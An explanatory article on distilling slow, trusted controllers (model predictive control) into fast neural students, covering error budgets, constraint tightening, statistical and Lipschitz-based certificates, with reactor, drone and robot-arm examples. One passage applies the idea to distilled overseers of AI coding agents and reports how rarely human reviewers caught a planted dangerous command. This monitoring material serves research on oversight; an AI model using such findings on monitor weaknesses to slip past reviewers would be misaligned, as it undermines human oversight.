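# Bounding how far a distilled policy can drift from its trusted teacher

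## Why copy a slow, trusted decision-maker, and what can go wrong?

Policy distillation trains a fast system, usually a neural network, to reproduce the decisions of a slower one. Engineers use it when the slow system decides well but takes too long, or needs too much hardware, to run for every decision. The copy is never perfect. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, has methods for determining in advance how much the copy can differ from the original before the original's safety no longer carries over.

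A copy of a slow decision-maker can be fast enough to use when the original is not. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) simulated a chemical reactor in which a flow of coolant removes the heat from the reaction. The coolant flow needs a new setting every 0.1 seconds, but their controller, which plans ahead before choosing each setting, took 0.71 seconds on average. A neural network that they trained on the controller's choices took 3 milliseconds.

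The same problem arises with an AI agent, here a language model that writes code, runs commands and sends messages on someone's behalf. An *overseer* (a person, an AI or a combination of them whose judgement people trust) could review every action before it takes effect. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and reviewing each one carefully could easily take as much time as the agent saves. As with the reactor, it is tempting to train a fast model to give the overseer's verdicts.

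### How model predictive control works

The slow controller in the reactor uses *model predictive control* (MPC). The *state* x is whatever one needs to know about the system at a given moment, here the concentration of the reacting chemical and the temperature. The *action* u is what the controller can set, the coolant flow. The *dynamics* are the rule f that gives the next state from the present state and action:

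x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

A *feedback law* π, which machine learning researchers call a policy, assigns an action u = π(x) to each state x. The *constraints* are limits that states and actions must respect at all times. In the reactor, concentration and temperature must stay within 0.2 of their target values, in the model's own units, and the coolant flow must stay between 0 and 2. In this literature, safety usually means only that the system stays within its constraints. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the dynamics more generally as a probability distribution over next states, and a policy as a distribution over actions. This more general form includes language models, which sample their words.

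An MPC controller has a model of the dynamics and an optimisation solver. At each time step it starts from the current state and considers sequences of N future actions, where N is the *horizon*. For any candidate sequence the model predicts the states that would follow. The solver looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost,

l(x(0), u(0)) + l(x(1), u(1)) + … + l(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N)),

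where l charges for distance from the target and for effort, and V charges for the state in which the plan ends. Sequences that break a constraint anywhere along the way are out. The controller then applies only the first action, throws away the rest of the plan and, one step later, does it all again from the new state. This looks wasteful, but it is how the controller copes with surprises: a disturbance or an error in the model shows up in the next measurement, and the next plan starts from there.

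A plan can satisfy every constraint for N steps and still lead to a state from which no admissible plan exists. Designers therefore often require the plan to end in a region around the target where a simple backup control law can hold the system indefinitely. With suitable end conditions, the controller has *recursive feasibility*, which means that if it has an admissible plan now, it will have one at every later step.

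The drawback is the amount of computation required. The reactor controller plans 180 steps ahead, so ten times a second it has to choose 180 coolant settings together while respecting limits at every step. Solving times also vary from one state to the next. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, simulated a drone moving up and down that needed a new thrust command every 50 milliseconds. Their solver averaged 42 milliseconds, just within the limit, but its slowest solution took 214 milliseconds. The neural copy took at most 2 milliseconds. Specialised solvers can be faster, for instance by starting from the previous solution, but according to Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, the time saved is often too small when the horizon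 is long or the problem is complex.

An older remedy, called *explicit MPC*, is to do the optimisation beforehand and store the answers. When the dynamics and constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic, the exact solution splits the possible states into flat-sided regions. Within each region, the best action is a fixed matrix times the state, plus a constant. At run time the controller only has to find which region the current state is in and apply that region's formula.

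But the number of regions in the table can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints. In *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, Karg and Lucia (2018) needed 2,317 regions and 692 kilobytes for two masses on springs, with four state variables and a horizon of only seven steps. A network that approximated the same feedback law took up 1.9 kilobytes, and the microcontroller on which they ran their networks had 32 kilobytes of working memory. For nonlinear systems such as the reactor, explicit methods can only approximate the feedback law, as Ghezzi (2025) notes in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC*.

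### Teachers, students and drift

The slow, trusted procedure is the *teacher*, and the fast learned policy is the *student*. *Distillation* is training the student on the teacher's outputs: run the teacher on many states, record its actions, and adjust the network until it gives nearly the same ones. *Drift* is the difference between what the student does and what the teacher would have done in the same situation. For a controller it is simply a distance between two actions,

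drift(x) = ‖student(x) − teacher(x)‖.

The *error budget* is the largest drift for which a stated safety guarantee still holds. For the reactor, Hertneck and colleagues set it at 0.0051 on a flow that ranges from 0 to 2, or about a quarter of one percent of the range. Each budget applies to one guarantee about one system, so it changes if the constraints change or if the guarantee has to cover more than constraint satisfaction.

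For AI systems, the slow teacher could be a person who reviews an agent's actions, a debate in which two AI systems attack each other's cases and a judge decides, or a reasoning model that works at length through a written policy before giving a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of the company's launches, and in some domains small, fast classifiers first picked out the content to review this way. Some proposals, such as iterated distillation and amplification, repeat the copying and use each student to help form the next teacher.

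An error budget measures only how far the distilled policy is from its teacher, so trust in the teacher needs separate evidence. Human reviewers, for example, can miss dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so to test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and partway through replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already seen 50 or more requests caught it about 5% of the time. A fast automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

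Nobody trained that check to copy these testers, but if we score it as their student, it disagreed with them on 806 of the 1,053 commands, a drift of 77%. In 800 of those cases, the person had let a dangerous command through. A tight limit on drift from the testers would therefore have ruled out the check, even though it was the better of the two. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at stake. Still, a student that faithfully copies a tired reviewer will repeat that reviewer's mistakes, only faster.

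### Putting a number on the difference

How much a given drift matters depends on how strongly the system responds to it. A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. The drone's dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 0.05 with respect to thrust, so a thrust error of 3 newtons shifts the next state by at most 0.15. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the teacher's Lipschitz constant for the drone at about 20, which is high enough that a small change in altitude or speed can call for quite a different thrust. A student that smooths over that change will get the thrust wrong on one side of it or the other.

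When a policy picks its actions at random, drift becomes a distance between probability distributions. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.4. The *KL divergence* is an asymmetric measure of how far one distribution P is from another, Q. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities over the outcomes a that P produces:

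KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is 0.51 nats when P is the fair coin and Q is the biased one, and 0.37 nats when the two are swapped.

The asymmetry can be much worse than that. Suppose the teacher is a coin with two heads, and the student is a coin that lands tails once in 1,000 tosses. The total variation distance is 0.001, and KL(teacher‖student) is about the same. But KL(student‖teacher) is infinite, because the student sometimes does something the teacher never does. If tails stands for deleting a production database, a developer needs to know which of these measures they are looking at.

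### Why a small average error is not enough

Distillation normally minimises an average loss. Ghezzi writes the training objective as the expected loss over a distribution of states, where a popular choice of loss is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's. But a safety constraint has to hold in every state the system visits, so a student can have a very low average loss and still violate the constraint in some states.

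Suppose a water tank overflows at 10 metres. Each minute the teacher measures the level and pumps water in or out, never aiming for a next level above 9.95 metres. (Planning against a stricter limit than the real one is called *constraint tightening*.) Student A matches the teacher exactly in 999 states out of 1,000. In the remaining state, where the teacher would fill the tank to 9.95 metres, student A overshoots by 0.1 metres and the tank overflows. Student A's average drift is still only 0.1 millimetres if all the states count equally.

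Student B overshoots by 0.01 metres in every state. Its average drift is a hundred times larger than student A's, but the tank never overflows because the next level is at most 9.96 metres, whatever the last one was. A student that stays within the error budget of 0.05 metres in every state will always keep the water at or below 10 metres. A low average drift, however small, doesn't guarantee this without some limit on how unevenly the drift is spread.

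Something like student A occurs in practice. Karg and Lucia trained their networks on mean squared error and compared them with the exact controllers over 10,000 simulated starts. By the usual measure of performance, the copies were excellent. The masses on springs took 1.5% longer to settle, and a pole balanced on a moving cart took 3.8% longer. But the number of runs that respected all the constraints fell by 2.3% and 4.9%, respectively. That might be tolerable for a thermostat, but in a reactor it would mean many accidents.

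Even when a student stays within its error budget, its worst error can be much larger than its average. Alsmeier and colleagues measured the drift of their drone controller along 100 simulated flights and found a mean of 0.19 newtons and a maximum of 1.35, against a budget of 3. For their reactor, with a budget of 0.05, the mean was 0.0000476 and the maximum was 0.000862, about 18 times as large. The largest error over all states may be bigger than the maximum found in the tested states.

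The average error also depends on which states are chosen for the average. If the training states come from runs the teacher controlled, they are the states a good controller reaches. When the student takes control, it makes a small error and lands in a slightly different state, perhaps one that the teacher would never have reached and that the student was never trained on. Its next error there may be larger. Ghezzi describes this as a failure to learn how to act in one's own distribution of states, and the resulting growth in drift is called *compounding error*. One response is *on-policy distillation*, in which the student acts and the teacher grades or corrects its actions, so the student trains on states it reaches itself.

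Exact MPC with a suitable design guarantees constraint satisfaction and recursive feasibility. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues note that a neural copy loses these guarantees unless its designers take specific steps to keep them. Otherwise, engineers have to add external protection through caps on the student's outputs, alarms for constraint violations, and an emergency stop. The reviewers consider this acceptable for inexpensive unmanned machines in low-risk settings, but prefer to restore the guarantees for more critical systems. The 5 centimetres of spare room in the water tank are the simplest example of a margin that can do this.

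## How can a controller be built to tolerate its student's mistakes?

In the water tank, the effect of a mistake lasts only a minute, because the teacher then measures the level and chooses the next level afresh. In most systems it lasts longer. If a student gives the chemical reactor slightly too much coolant, the temperature will be off for many steps, and a plan that would have stayed just inside the limits may cross them. A teacher that plans 180 steps ahead therefore needs a margin at every step, and its designers have to work out how large each margin should be.

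### Treating mistakes as a disturbance

Real systems never follow their models exactly. Wind pushes a drone sideways, or a worn valve lets through more coolant than it was set to. *Robust* MPC plans so that the system respects its constraints under any disturbance up to a stated size. Hertneck and colleagues applied this existing theory to distillation by treating the student's mistakes as a disturbance. If the teacher would set the coolant flow to 0.800 and the student sets it to 0.803, the reactor does exactly what it would do with the teacher in control and a valve that lets through 0.003 too much.

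In symbols,

student(x) = teacher(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ η,

where η (the Greek letter eta) is the error budget. The designer first builds a teacher that keeps the system within its constraints under every possible sequence of disturbances up to η. Then the designer trains a student and checks that its drift stays within η. If it does, every run of the student is also a run of the teacher with a permitted disturbance, and the proof for the teacher covers it.

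The proof assumes the worst case, so it holds whatever the cause of the student's error, even if the student errs in the same direction at every step or errs most at the most dangerous moment. It also doesn't depend on the student's internal structure, so any other method of fitting a function could replace the neural network. Alsmeier and colleagues use the same argument for their drone, converting the error in thrust into a bounded error in the next state.

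The argument does depend on measuring drift against the robust teacher, which is more cautious than an ordinary MPC controller.

### How far one mistake can spread

In the reactor, an extra unit of coolant flow changes the next state by at most λ = 0.0055, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the action. With an error budget of η = 0.0051, a single mistake moves the next state by at most 0.000028, while the limits are 0.2 away from the target. However, this deviation may grow over the rest of the plan.

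The simplest way to bound this growth is to use the Lipschitz constant with respect to the state. If the gap between two nearby states can grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, it can be 2.5 times as large after five steps and more than 10^14 times as large after 180, which no margin could absorb. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an earlier method that tightened the constraints this way would have required an η of at most 10^-41 for the reactor. No student could be that accurate, because ordinary computer arithmetic has only about 16 significant digits.

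The bound is so pessimistic because it leaves out the possibility of steering back. One step after the mistake, the controller measures the new state and can start correcting. Hertneck and colleagues therefore assume that the system is *incrementally stabilizable*. Let z be the planned state, v the planned action and x the actual state, somewhere near z. There has to be a correction rule κ(x, z, v) that brings the actual system closer to the planned one. Closeness here means a function V that behaves like a squared distance:

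c₁‖x − z‖² ≤ V(x, z) ≤ c₂‖x − z‖²

V(x⁺, z⁺) ≤ ρ V(x, z), with ρ < 1

Here x⁺ is the state that follows x under the correction rule, and z⁺ is the state that follows z under the planned action. κ must also differ from v by at most a constant times ‖x − z‖. These conditions only have to hold when x and z are close.

For the reactor, ρ is 0.9913. Since V is like a squared distance, the distance is multiplied by √ρ = 0.9956 at each step. At ten steps per second, it takes about 16 seconds to halve. This is slow, but the gap no longer grows. Hertneck and colleagues found these constants by solving matrix inequalities on a grid of states and actions. The results hold between the grid points only if the grid is fine enough.

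### Tightening the limits step by step

The teacher now plans against limits that get stricter the further ahead it looks. At step k of the plan, it multiplies every limit by 1 − ε_k, where

ε_k = ε (1 − √ρ^k) / (1 − √ρ).

This is the sum ε + ε√ρ + ε(√ρ)² + … with k terms. The number ε is the room needed for one new mistake, as a fraction of the limits, and it is proportional to both η and λ. By step k of the plan, the student may have made k mistakes. The latest one requires the full ε, the one before it requires ε√ρ because its effect has shrunk by a factor of √ρ, and so on.

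In the reactor, ε is 0.0022. The limits shrink by 0.2% at the first step ahead, 2% at the tenth, 16% at the 90th and about 27% at the 180th, so at the end of the plan, temperature and concentration have to be within 0.145 of their targets instead of 0.2. The present state is still allowed the full 0.2, and the present action loses only η at each end of its range, in case the student overshoots. With an infinite horizon, the limits would shrink only to about half their original size (Hertneck and colleagues give 51.7%), whereas under the Lipschitz method a long enough plan has no room left.

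A larger budget η makes the student easier to train, but it also makes the teacher more conservative and able to find a plan from fewer states. In the reactor, a budget four times as large would leave no room at the end of the horizon. Constraint tightening can also worsen the controller's performance, as Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) point out in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. A controller that keeps away from the limits may have to give up the optimal trajectory.

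### Why there is always another plan

The reason for the formula for ε_k is clear from the proof of recursive feasibility, which Hertneck and colleagues give in full. Suppose the teacher has an admissible plan, and the student applies the plan's first action with an error of up to η. The system then arrives up to λη away from the predicted state, and the proof must show that an admissible plan still exists from there.

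There is, and the proof constructs one. Take the rest of the old plan and add the correction κ at every step. At step k of the old plan, the gap between the corrected path and the old one is at most ε√ρ^(k−1), as a fraction of the limits. The old plan had already left a margin of ε_k there. But time has moved on by one step, so the same moment is now only k − 1 steps ahead, and the new plan needs a margin of only ε_(k−1). The difference is

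ε_k − ε_(k−1) = ε√ρ^(k−1),

which is exactly the largest possible gap. The corrected path therefore fits within the new limits, and the same reasoning applies again at the next step, and at every step after that. The controller never has to use this plan. The teacher may well find a cheaper one, and all the proof has to show is that an admissible plan exists.

The new plan also needs one extra step at the end, because the horizon has moved forward. Every plan ends in the *terminal set*, the region where the backup control law works, so that law supplies the extra step. The law has to keep the system in this region even if what remains of the student's mistake pushes it outwards, and both the region and the law's actions have to respect the tightened limits. Each step under the law also has to reduce the remaining cost by at least the cost of that step, which makes the system settle. The reactor's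 terminal set is very small, extending less than 0.004 from the target in any direction.

Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that if the system starts in any state for which the teacher has a plan, and disturbances never exceed η, it always satisfies its constraints and settles in a neighbourhood of the target. This neighbourhood shrinks as η decreases.

The numbers for the reactor's terminal set seem to contain a slip. To show that the leftover error cannot push the system out of the set, Hertneck and colleagues compare a bound of 2.938 × 10^-6 with a permitted value of 3.185 × 10^-6, and the test passes narrowly. But their formula contains a factor of two that the first number apparently leaves out. With the parameters they print, the bound is about 5.8 × 10^-6, and the test fails. It would pass with an error budget η of about 0.0028, or with a longer horizon. The theorem is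 unaffected. The network may well meet the smaller budget too, since most of its errors on the training states were below 0.0001, but confirming this would require new testing. The results below are for the published budget of 0.0051.

### From theorem to working controller

Hertneck and colleagues turn all this into a procedure with six steps:

1. Show that the system is incrementally stabilizable, and calculate λ, ρ and the other constants.
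2. Choose the error budget η.
3. Design the robust teacher: calculate the tightened limits, find a terminal set and check that the leftover mistake cannot push the system out of it. If it can, reduce η or lengthen the horizon.
4. Run the teacher on many states and train the student on its actions.
5. Test the student on randomly chosen runs.
6. If it fails, go back to step 4.

For the reactor, the teacher ran at every point on a grid of possible states spaced 0.00025 apart and found a plan at 1.6 million of them. The small network trained on these samples had layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons and fewer than 3,000 parameters.

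The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core PC. Much of that time must have been spent running the teacher, since at 0.71 seconds per decision, the training samples alone would keep a single core busy for about 315 hours. The student never needed more than 5.6 milliseconds for a decision in 100 trials, whereas the teacher took between 0.55 and 1.22 seconds.

A grid is practical only because the reactor has two state variables. A third variable with the same range and spacing would multiply the number of grid points by 1,600.

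### Testing the student on whole runs

A large enough network can in principle approximate the teacher arbitrarily closely, but nobody can tell beforehand whether training will find such a network. Some researchers, including Alsmeier and colleagues, try to prove the error bound for every state. Hertneck and colleagues instead test the student on a random sample.

Each test run starts the simulated reactor in a random state and lets the student control it until it reaches the terminal set. At each step, the teacher computes the action it would have taken in the same state. The run passes only if the student's action is within η of the teacher's at every step.

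Testing whole runs is important because even if 99% of individual states were within budget, a typical run could still pass through a state that is over budget. Wang and colleagues similarly say of their own method, which bounds the student's extra cost, that a statistical bound allowing exceptions in some states does not by itself guarantee anything about the system under the student's control.

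Hertneck and colleagues tested 34,980 runs, of which 99.87% passed. To get from this sample to the true pass rate, they use *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value:

P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ m) ≤ 2 exp(−2nm²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01, for 99% confidence, gives m = 0.0087 when n = 34,980. Subtracting m from 0.9987 leaves 0.99. So with 99% confidence, at least 99% of runs stay within budget, and by the theorem those runs respect the constraints.

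If the test fails, the procedure for choosing n adds more runs and tries again, up to some maximum. Each attempt gives a bad student another chance to pass by luck, so the overall chance of a false pass can exceed 1%. One remedy, used in a more recent version of the method, is to require the student to pass again on fresh runs before accepting it.

### What a 99% guarantee leaves open

About 45 of the 34,980 runs went over budget. The theorem no longer covers those runs, though the reactor didn't necessarily break a limit in any of them. But a guarantee that leaves out 1% of runs is weak for a system that starts often. If each start has a 1% chance of going over budget, the chance of at least one such run in 100 independent starts is 63%. An engineer might accept this if a fallback controller can take over when the student drifts too far from its teacher.

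The 99% also depends on where the runs begin. Hertneck and colleagues drew the starting states uniformly from all those in which the teacher has a plan. As they note, the reactor in operation has to start from the same distribution, so that distribution has to be known. Suppose the student is unreliable in a region that makes up 1% of the states, and the plant's operators start the reactor there every morning. Every run could then exceed the error budget, even though the certificate would still be correct.

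A partial remedy is to allow for some mismatch between the test and operation. If no state is more than ten times as likely in operation as in the test, the rate of runs over budget is at most ten times as high. A guarantee that 99% of runs stay within budget then falls to 90%. To keep the guarantee at 99%, 99.9% of runs in the test would have to stay within budget.

### How many runs does a rare failure take?

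For a reactor or a car, one failure in 100 is far too many. Suppose a developer wants to show with 99% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails. If the true failure rate were q, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs would be (1 − q)^n. The developer needs enough runs to make this at most 1% when q is one in a million:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 4.6 million

All 4.6 million runs have to succeed. If one fails, the developer needs about 6.6 million in total. For a failure-free test at 99% confidence, the number of runs needed is roughly 4.6 divided by the failure rate the developer wants to rule out.

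Hoeffding's inequality asks for far more, because its margin m is equally wide whether the pass rate is near 50% or near 100%:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 26,492 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 265 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 2.6 trillion |

Even 4.6 million runs take a long time when the teacher has to check each decision. If a run of the reactor lasts 100 steps and the teacher takes 0.71 seconds for each, the test would take a single processor about ten years. Several processors can share the work, but better teachers are usually slower, which makes such a test harder to run.

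A faster test ignores drift and records only whether the system breaks a constraint. The teacher doesn't have to run, and at 3 milliseconds per decision the same 4.6 million runs would take 16 days. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) describes such a test, which can allow for a fixed number of failed runs and for several candidate networks. Testing more candidates raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, but the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the one-in-a-million target with no failed runs allowed, going from one network to 100 raises the requirement from 4.6 million runs to 9.2 million.

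Such a test doesn't need the theorem, but a robust teacher is still useful because the student has to pass the test. Karg and Lucia's networks copied ordinary MPC controllers very closely and still broke more constraints than the originals. A student that copies a more cautious teacher has room for small errors.

### On a real robot arm

The tests so far assume that the simulation is exact. In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a real robot, whose movements differ slightly from the model's predictions. Their controller moves the hand of a KUKA arm to a target position by choosing accelerations for four joints, but the arm's built-in electronics don't carry out these accelerations perfectly. The largest difference they measured between predicted and actual movements was 0.06 in the model's units. They designed the controller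 to tolerate errors of up to 0.1, which left a margin for safety.

The student's mistakes and the model's errors now have to share one budget. Nubert and colleagues express both as displacements of the next state. If the teacher can withstand a total displacement of w, and the model can be off by w_model, the student has to satisfy

distance between the next states under student and teacher ≤ w − w_model.

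By the triangle inequality, the combined displacement is never larger than the sizes of the two displacements added together. If the teacher can withstand a displacement of ten units and model error causes up to six, the student's mistakes can cause up to four. A more accurate model would leave room for larger mistakes by the student.

This criterion also measures drift more sensibly than a limit on the action, because an error in the action counts only to the extent that it moves the arm. The student can therefore make larger errors where they have little effect.

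Without a network, the robust controller worked well. It chose a new action every 400 milliseconds, and in thousands of runs the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle. Training the student was harder because its decisions depend on 11 numbers (four joint angles, four joint speeds and three coordinates of the target), too many for a fine grid. Nubert and colleagues simplified the task by dropping the external obstacles and requiring only that the arm not hit itself. They then collected about 50 million samples from random states and simulated runs, and trained a network with 20 hidden layers and about 5 million parameters. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control with Guarantees* (Nubert, 2019) reports that collecting these samples was the bottleneck of the whole process.

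The student network took about 1 millisecond per decision, 200 times faster than the optimisation, and the arm followed moving targets more closely. But the student met the criterion at only about 90% of the sampled points. If failures were independent, only about one in 200 runs of 50 steps would meet it throughout. Failures probably cluster, so the share may be higher, but Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that 90% is not enough for a high-probability guarantee on whole runs. They saw no failures in the experiments they report, although the controller sometimes exceeded its acceleration limits. They attribute this mainly to noisy measurements, which the design did not account for, combined with a feedback law that reacted strongly to them.

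So the robot had a robust teacher and a fast student, but no certificate that the student was accurate enough for the teacher's robustness to cover its errors. Going from two inputs to 11 made the network much harder to train to the required accuracy, even with about 30 times as many samples as for the reactor.

### A recent version with a stricter budget

Yu, Sun and colleagues (*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, 2026) return to a small simulated system, with two state variables and one action. They tighten the constraints by the Lipschitz method that was unworkable for the reactor. It works here because the teacher plans only five steps ahead, and states that can move apart by a factor of 1.2 per step stay manageably close over that span. On a grid of about 160,000 possible starting states, there were only 95 from which the teacher could find a plan without the tightening but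 not with it.

Their error budget is 0.00026 for an action that ranges from −2 to 2. Relative to the range, that is about 40 times as strict as the reactor's. They chose it to satisfy a stability condition, which in this case is much more demanding than staying within the limits. The student must also reproduce the teacher's entire five-step plan within this budget, even though the system carries out only the first action.

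To test the student, Yu and colleagues replace Hoeffding's inequality with the *empirical Bernstein inequality*, which accounts for how much the results vary. When nearly all runs pass, the results vary little and the margin can be narrower. Of their 100,000 simulated runs, 90.95% stayed within budget. At 99.999% confidence, the new inequality gives a lower bound of 90.47% on the true rate, compared with 90.17% for Hoeffding's. The gain is small because so many runs failed. For the reactor, where 99.87% of runs passed, the new inequality would have raised the guaranteed rate from 99% to about 99.8%. Yu and colleagues also require the student to pass again on a fresh set of runs, which mostly solves the problem of repeated testing.

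The speed-up matters less in this example. The student takes 0.028 milliseconds per decision and the teacher takes 2.1, but the system needs a new action only every 100 milliseconds, so the teacher was already fast enough.

The guarantee covers only 90% of runs, but when Yu and colleagues simulated another 500,000 runs and checked the constraints directly, every run stayed within the limits and reached the target. By the rule for failure-free tests, this puts the failure rate below one in 100,000 with 99% confidence, as long as the model is exact and the starting states come from the same distribution. Roughly 9% of runs go over the error budget, but almost none of them are unsafe. The budget assumes that every mistake pushes the system in the worst possible direction by the largest possible amount, and the student's actual mistakes were much less harmful.

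## Can the error bound be proved for every state?

A test on whole runs leaves a small share of them uncovered, and its result depends on where the runs start. A proof that the drift stays within the error budget in every state would have neither limitation. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues call such guarantees strict, as opposed to probabilistic.

There are infinitely many states, and the teacher can compute its action for only a finite number of them. Any proof therefore has to bound how much the drift can grow between the states where it is measured.

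### Filling the gaps between training points

One way to prove the bound for every state uses the Lipschitz constants of the teacher and the student. Suppose their actions nearly match at a training point x*, and x is a nearby state. Between x* and x, each policy's action changes by at most that policy's Lipschitz constant times the distance. In the worst case, the two actions move in opposite directions, and the drift grows by the sum of the two changes.

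To prove this, Alsmeier and colleagues split the drift at x into three differences:

teacher(x) − student(x) = [teacher(x) − teacher(x*)] + [teacher(x*) − student(x*)] + [student(x*) − student(x)]

By the triangle inequality, the left side is no larger than the sizes of the three brackets added together. If the drift is at most η_D at every training point, then

drift(x) ≤ L_teacher ‖x − x*‖ + η_D + L_student ‖x − x*‖.

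This is at most the error budget η as long as the distance from x to x* is no more than

δ = (η − η_D) / (L_teacher + L_student).

If every state has a suitable training point within δ, the student never drifts from the teacher by more than η. The teacher's guarantees then also hold for the student, provided the teacher was designed to tolerate errors of that size.

A training point x* is suitable only if the teacher's action changes smoothly between x* and x. An MPC controller's states fall into regions according to which limits the plan reaches. The action varies smoothly inside a region but can change abruptly at a border. An earlier version of the proof, in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025), assumed that a single Lipschitz constant held across the whole state space, which is not guaranteed for nonlinear MPC. The 2026 version instead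 requires x* to lie in the same smooth region as x.

The formula is useful because engineers can apply it before training. They choose η and η_D, set a limit L_student on the student's Lipschitz constant, estimate the teacher's, and calculate δ. Then they lay out training points so that no state is more than δ from the nearest one. After training, they check only that the student met the targets η_D and L_student. If it did not, they train again.

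### A reactor with four state variables

Alsmeier and colleagues tried this on a simulated reactor with four state variables, the concentrations of four chemicals. Each must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The controller sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1 and 1.5. They chose an error budget of 0.05, a tenth of that range, and allowed a drift of 0.01 at the training points. With Lipschitz constants of 3.15 for the teacher and 3.5 for the student,

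δ = (0.05 − 0.01) / (3.15 + 3.5) = 0.0060.

They kept the student's Lipschitz constant below 3.5 during training. Each layer of a network can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, and multiplying these factors gives an upper bound for the whole network. Whenever a training step pushed the product above 3.5, they shrank all the weight matrices by the same factor. The finished student had a bound of 3.4999.

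Covering the states at this spacing took 6.4 million training points. At the teacher's average of 20.7 milliseconds per decision, a single processor would need about 37 hours to compute the actions for all of them. The network trained on them has only about 2,300 parameters and takes 0.59 milliseconds per decision. The speed-up was not strictly necessary, since this reactor needs a new setting only every 30 seconds.

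The student's largest drift was 0.0014 on the training points and 0.00086 in 100 simulated runs, both well below the limit the certificate required. None of the runs broke a constraint.

Most of this gap comes from assuming that teacher and student move in opposite directions, each as fast as it can, whereas a student trained to copy the teacher mostly moves with it. Even replacing 0.01 in the formula with the measured training error of 0.0014 only lowers the guaranteed bound from 0.05 to 0.041. If Alsmeier and colleagues had known in advance that the training error would be this small, they could have spaced the points further apart and used about 2.9 million.

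### What the budget costs the teacher

A large budget allows wider spacing, but the teacher has to plan around it. Alsmeier and colleagues tighten the constraints by the Lipschitz method. For their drone, the largest permitted mistake shifts the next state by up to 0.15, and they add 0.001 for other disturbances. The gap between the planned and the actual path can then grow by 5% per step. After 29 steps, it can be as large as

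0.151 × (1.05²⁹ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ 9.4.

The drone may fly at altitudes between −20 and 40 metres and at vertical speeds of up to 25 metres per second in either direction. These limits apply up to the 30th step of the plan, where the teacher has to stay 9.4 units inside both ends of each range. That removes about 31% of the allowed altitudes and 37% of the allowed speeds, although the plan reaches only a second and a half ahead. With a longer horizon, no allowed speeds would be left by the 46th step. For the reactor's teacher, the same formula removes about a quarter of each concentration range nine steps ahead.

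A correction rule like the one Hertneck and colleagues used could slow this growth or stop it. Alsmeier and colleagues mention the option but leave it out, because someone would first have to show that the rule pulls the paths together.

A smaller budget would leave the teacher more room but require many more training points. If the reactor's budget were 0.025 instead of 0.05, with the same allowance of 0.01 at the training points, δ would shrink by a factor of 2.7. In four dimensions, that would multiply the number of points by about 50, to more than 300 million.

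### How solid is the proof?

The triangle inequality always holds, but some of the numbers in the formula are estimates. The student's Lipschitz constant is a true upper bound, but Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the teacher's by slightly changing the state at 10,000 sampled states, measuring how much the action changed, and taking the steepest slope they found. The true maximum could be higher, and they added no safety margin for the reactor.

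The measured training error of 0.0014 is low enough, though, that the bound of 0.05 would still hold if the teacher's constant were as high as 4.59, about 45% above the estimate.

The finished student also provides a check on the estimate. Neighbouring training points are about 0.006 apart, so the student's action changes by at most 0.021 between them. The student's action is within 0.0014 of the teacher's at both points, so the teacher's action can change by at most 0.024. That corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of about 4.0, which is within the slack. The estimate could still be too low if the teacher changes sharply between grid points, but a steep slope across several points would have produced a larger training error.

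The boundary of the set of states to cover is also an estimate. Alsmeier and colleagues ran the teacher on a coarse grid of 194,481 states and kept the 60,626 from which it found a plan. These grid points are 0.02 apart, more than three times δ, so some states near the edge of the set may have no training point close enough, even though the teacher has a plan from them.

The requirement that both states lie in the same smooth region is harder to check. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that spacing the training points closely does not ensure it, because the regions can have any shape. A region thinner than the grid spacing could contain no training points. Their main theorem therefore assumes that each state has a training point in its own region. It also assumes that small random disturbances act on the system, so the probability of landing exactly on a border is zero.

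How much this matters depends on how the teacher's action changes at the borders. If only its rate of change differs there, the bound still holds, because we can add up the changes on either side. A jump in the action is more serious. For example, when a drone flies straight at a tree, its teacher might steer left from one position and right from another a millimetre away. A student with a finite Lipschitz constant has to pass through the actions in between, so close to the border it will be wrong by at least half the jump. If the jump is more than twice the error budget, no amount of training data will keep such a student within budget everywhere. The reactor's teacher seems to have no jumps of that size, since its action changes by at most 0.024 between neighbouring training points.

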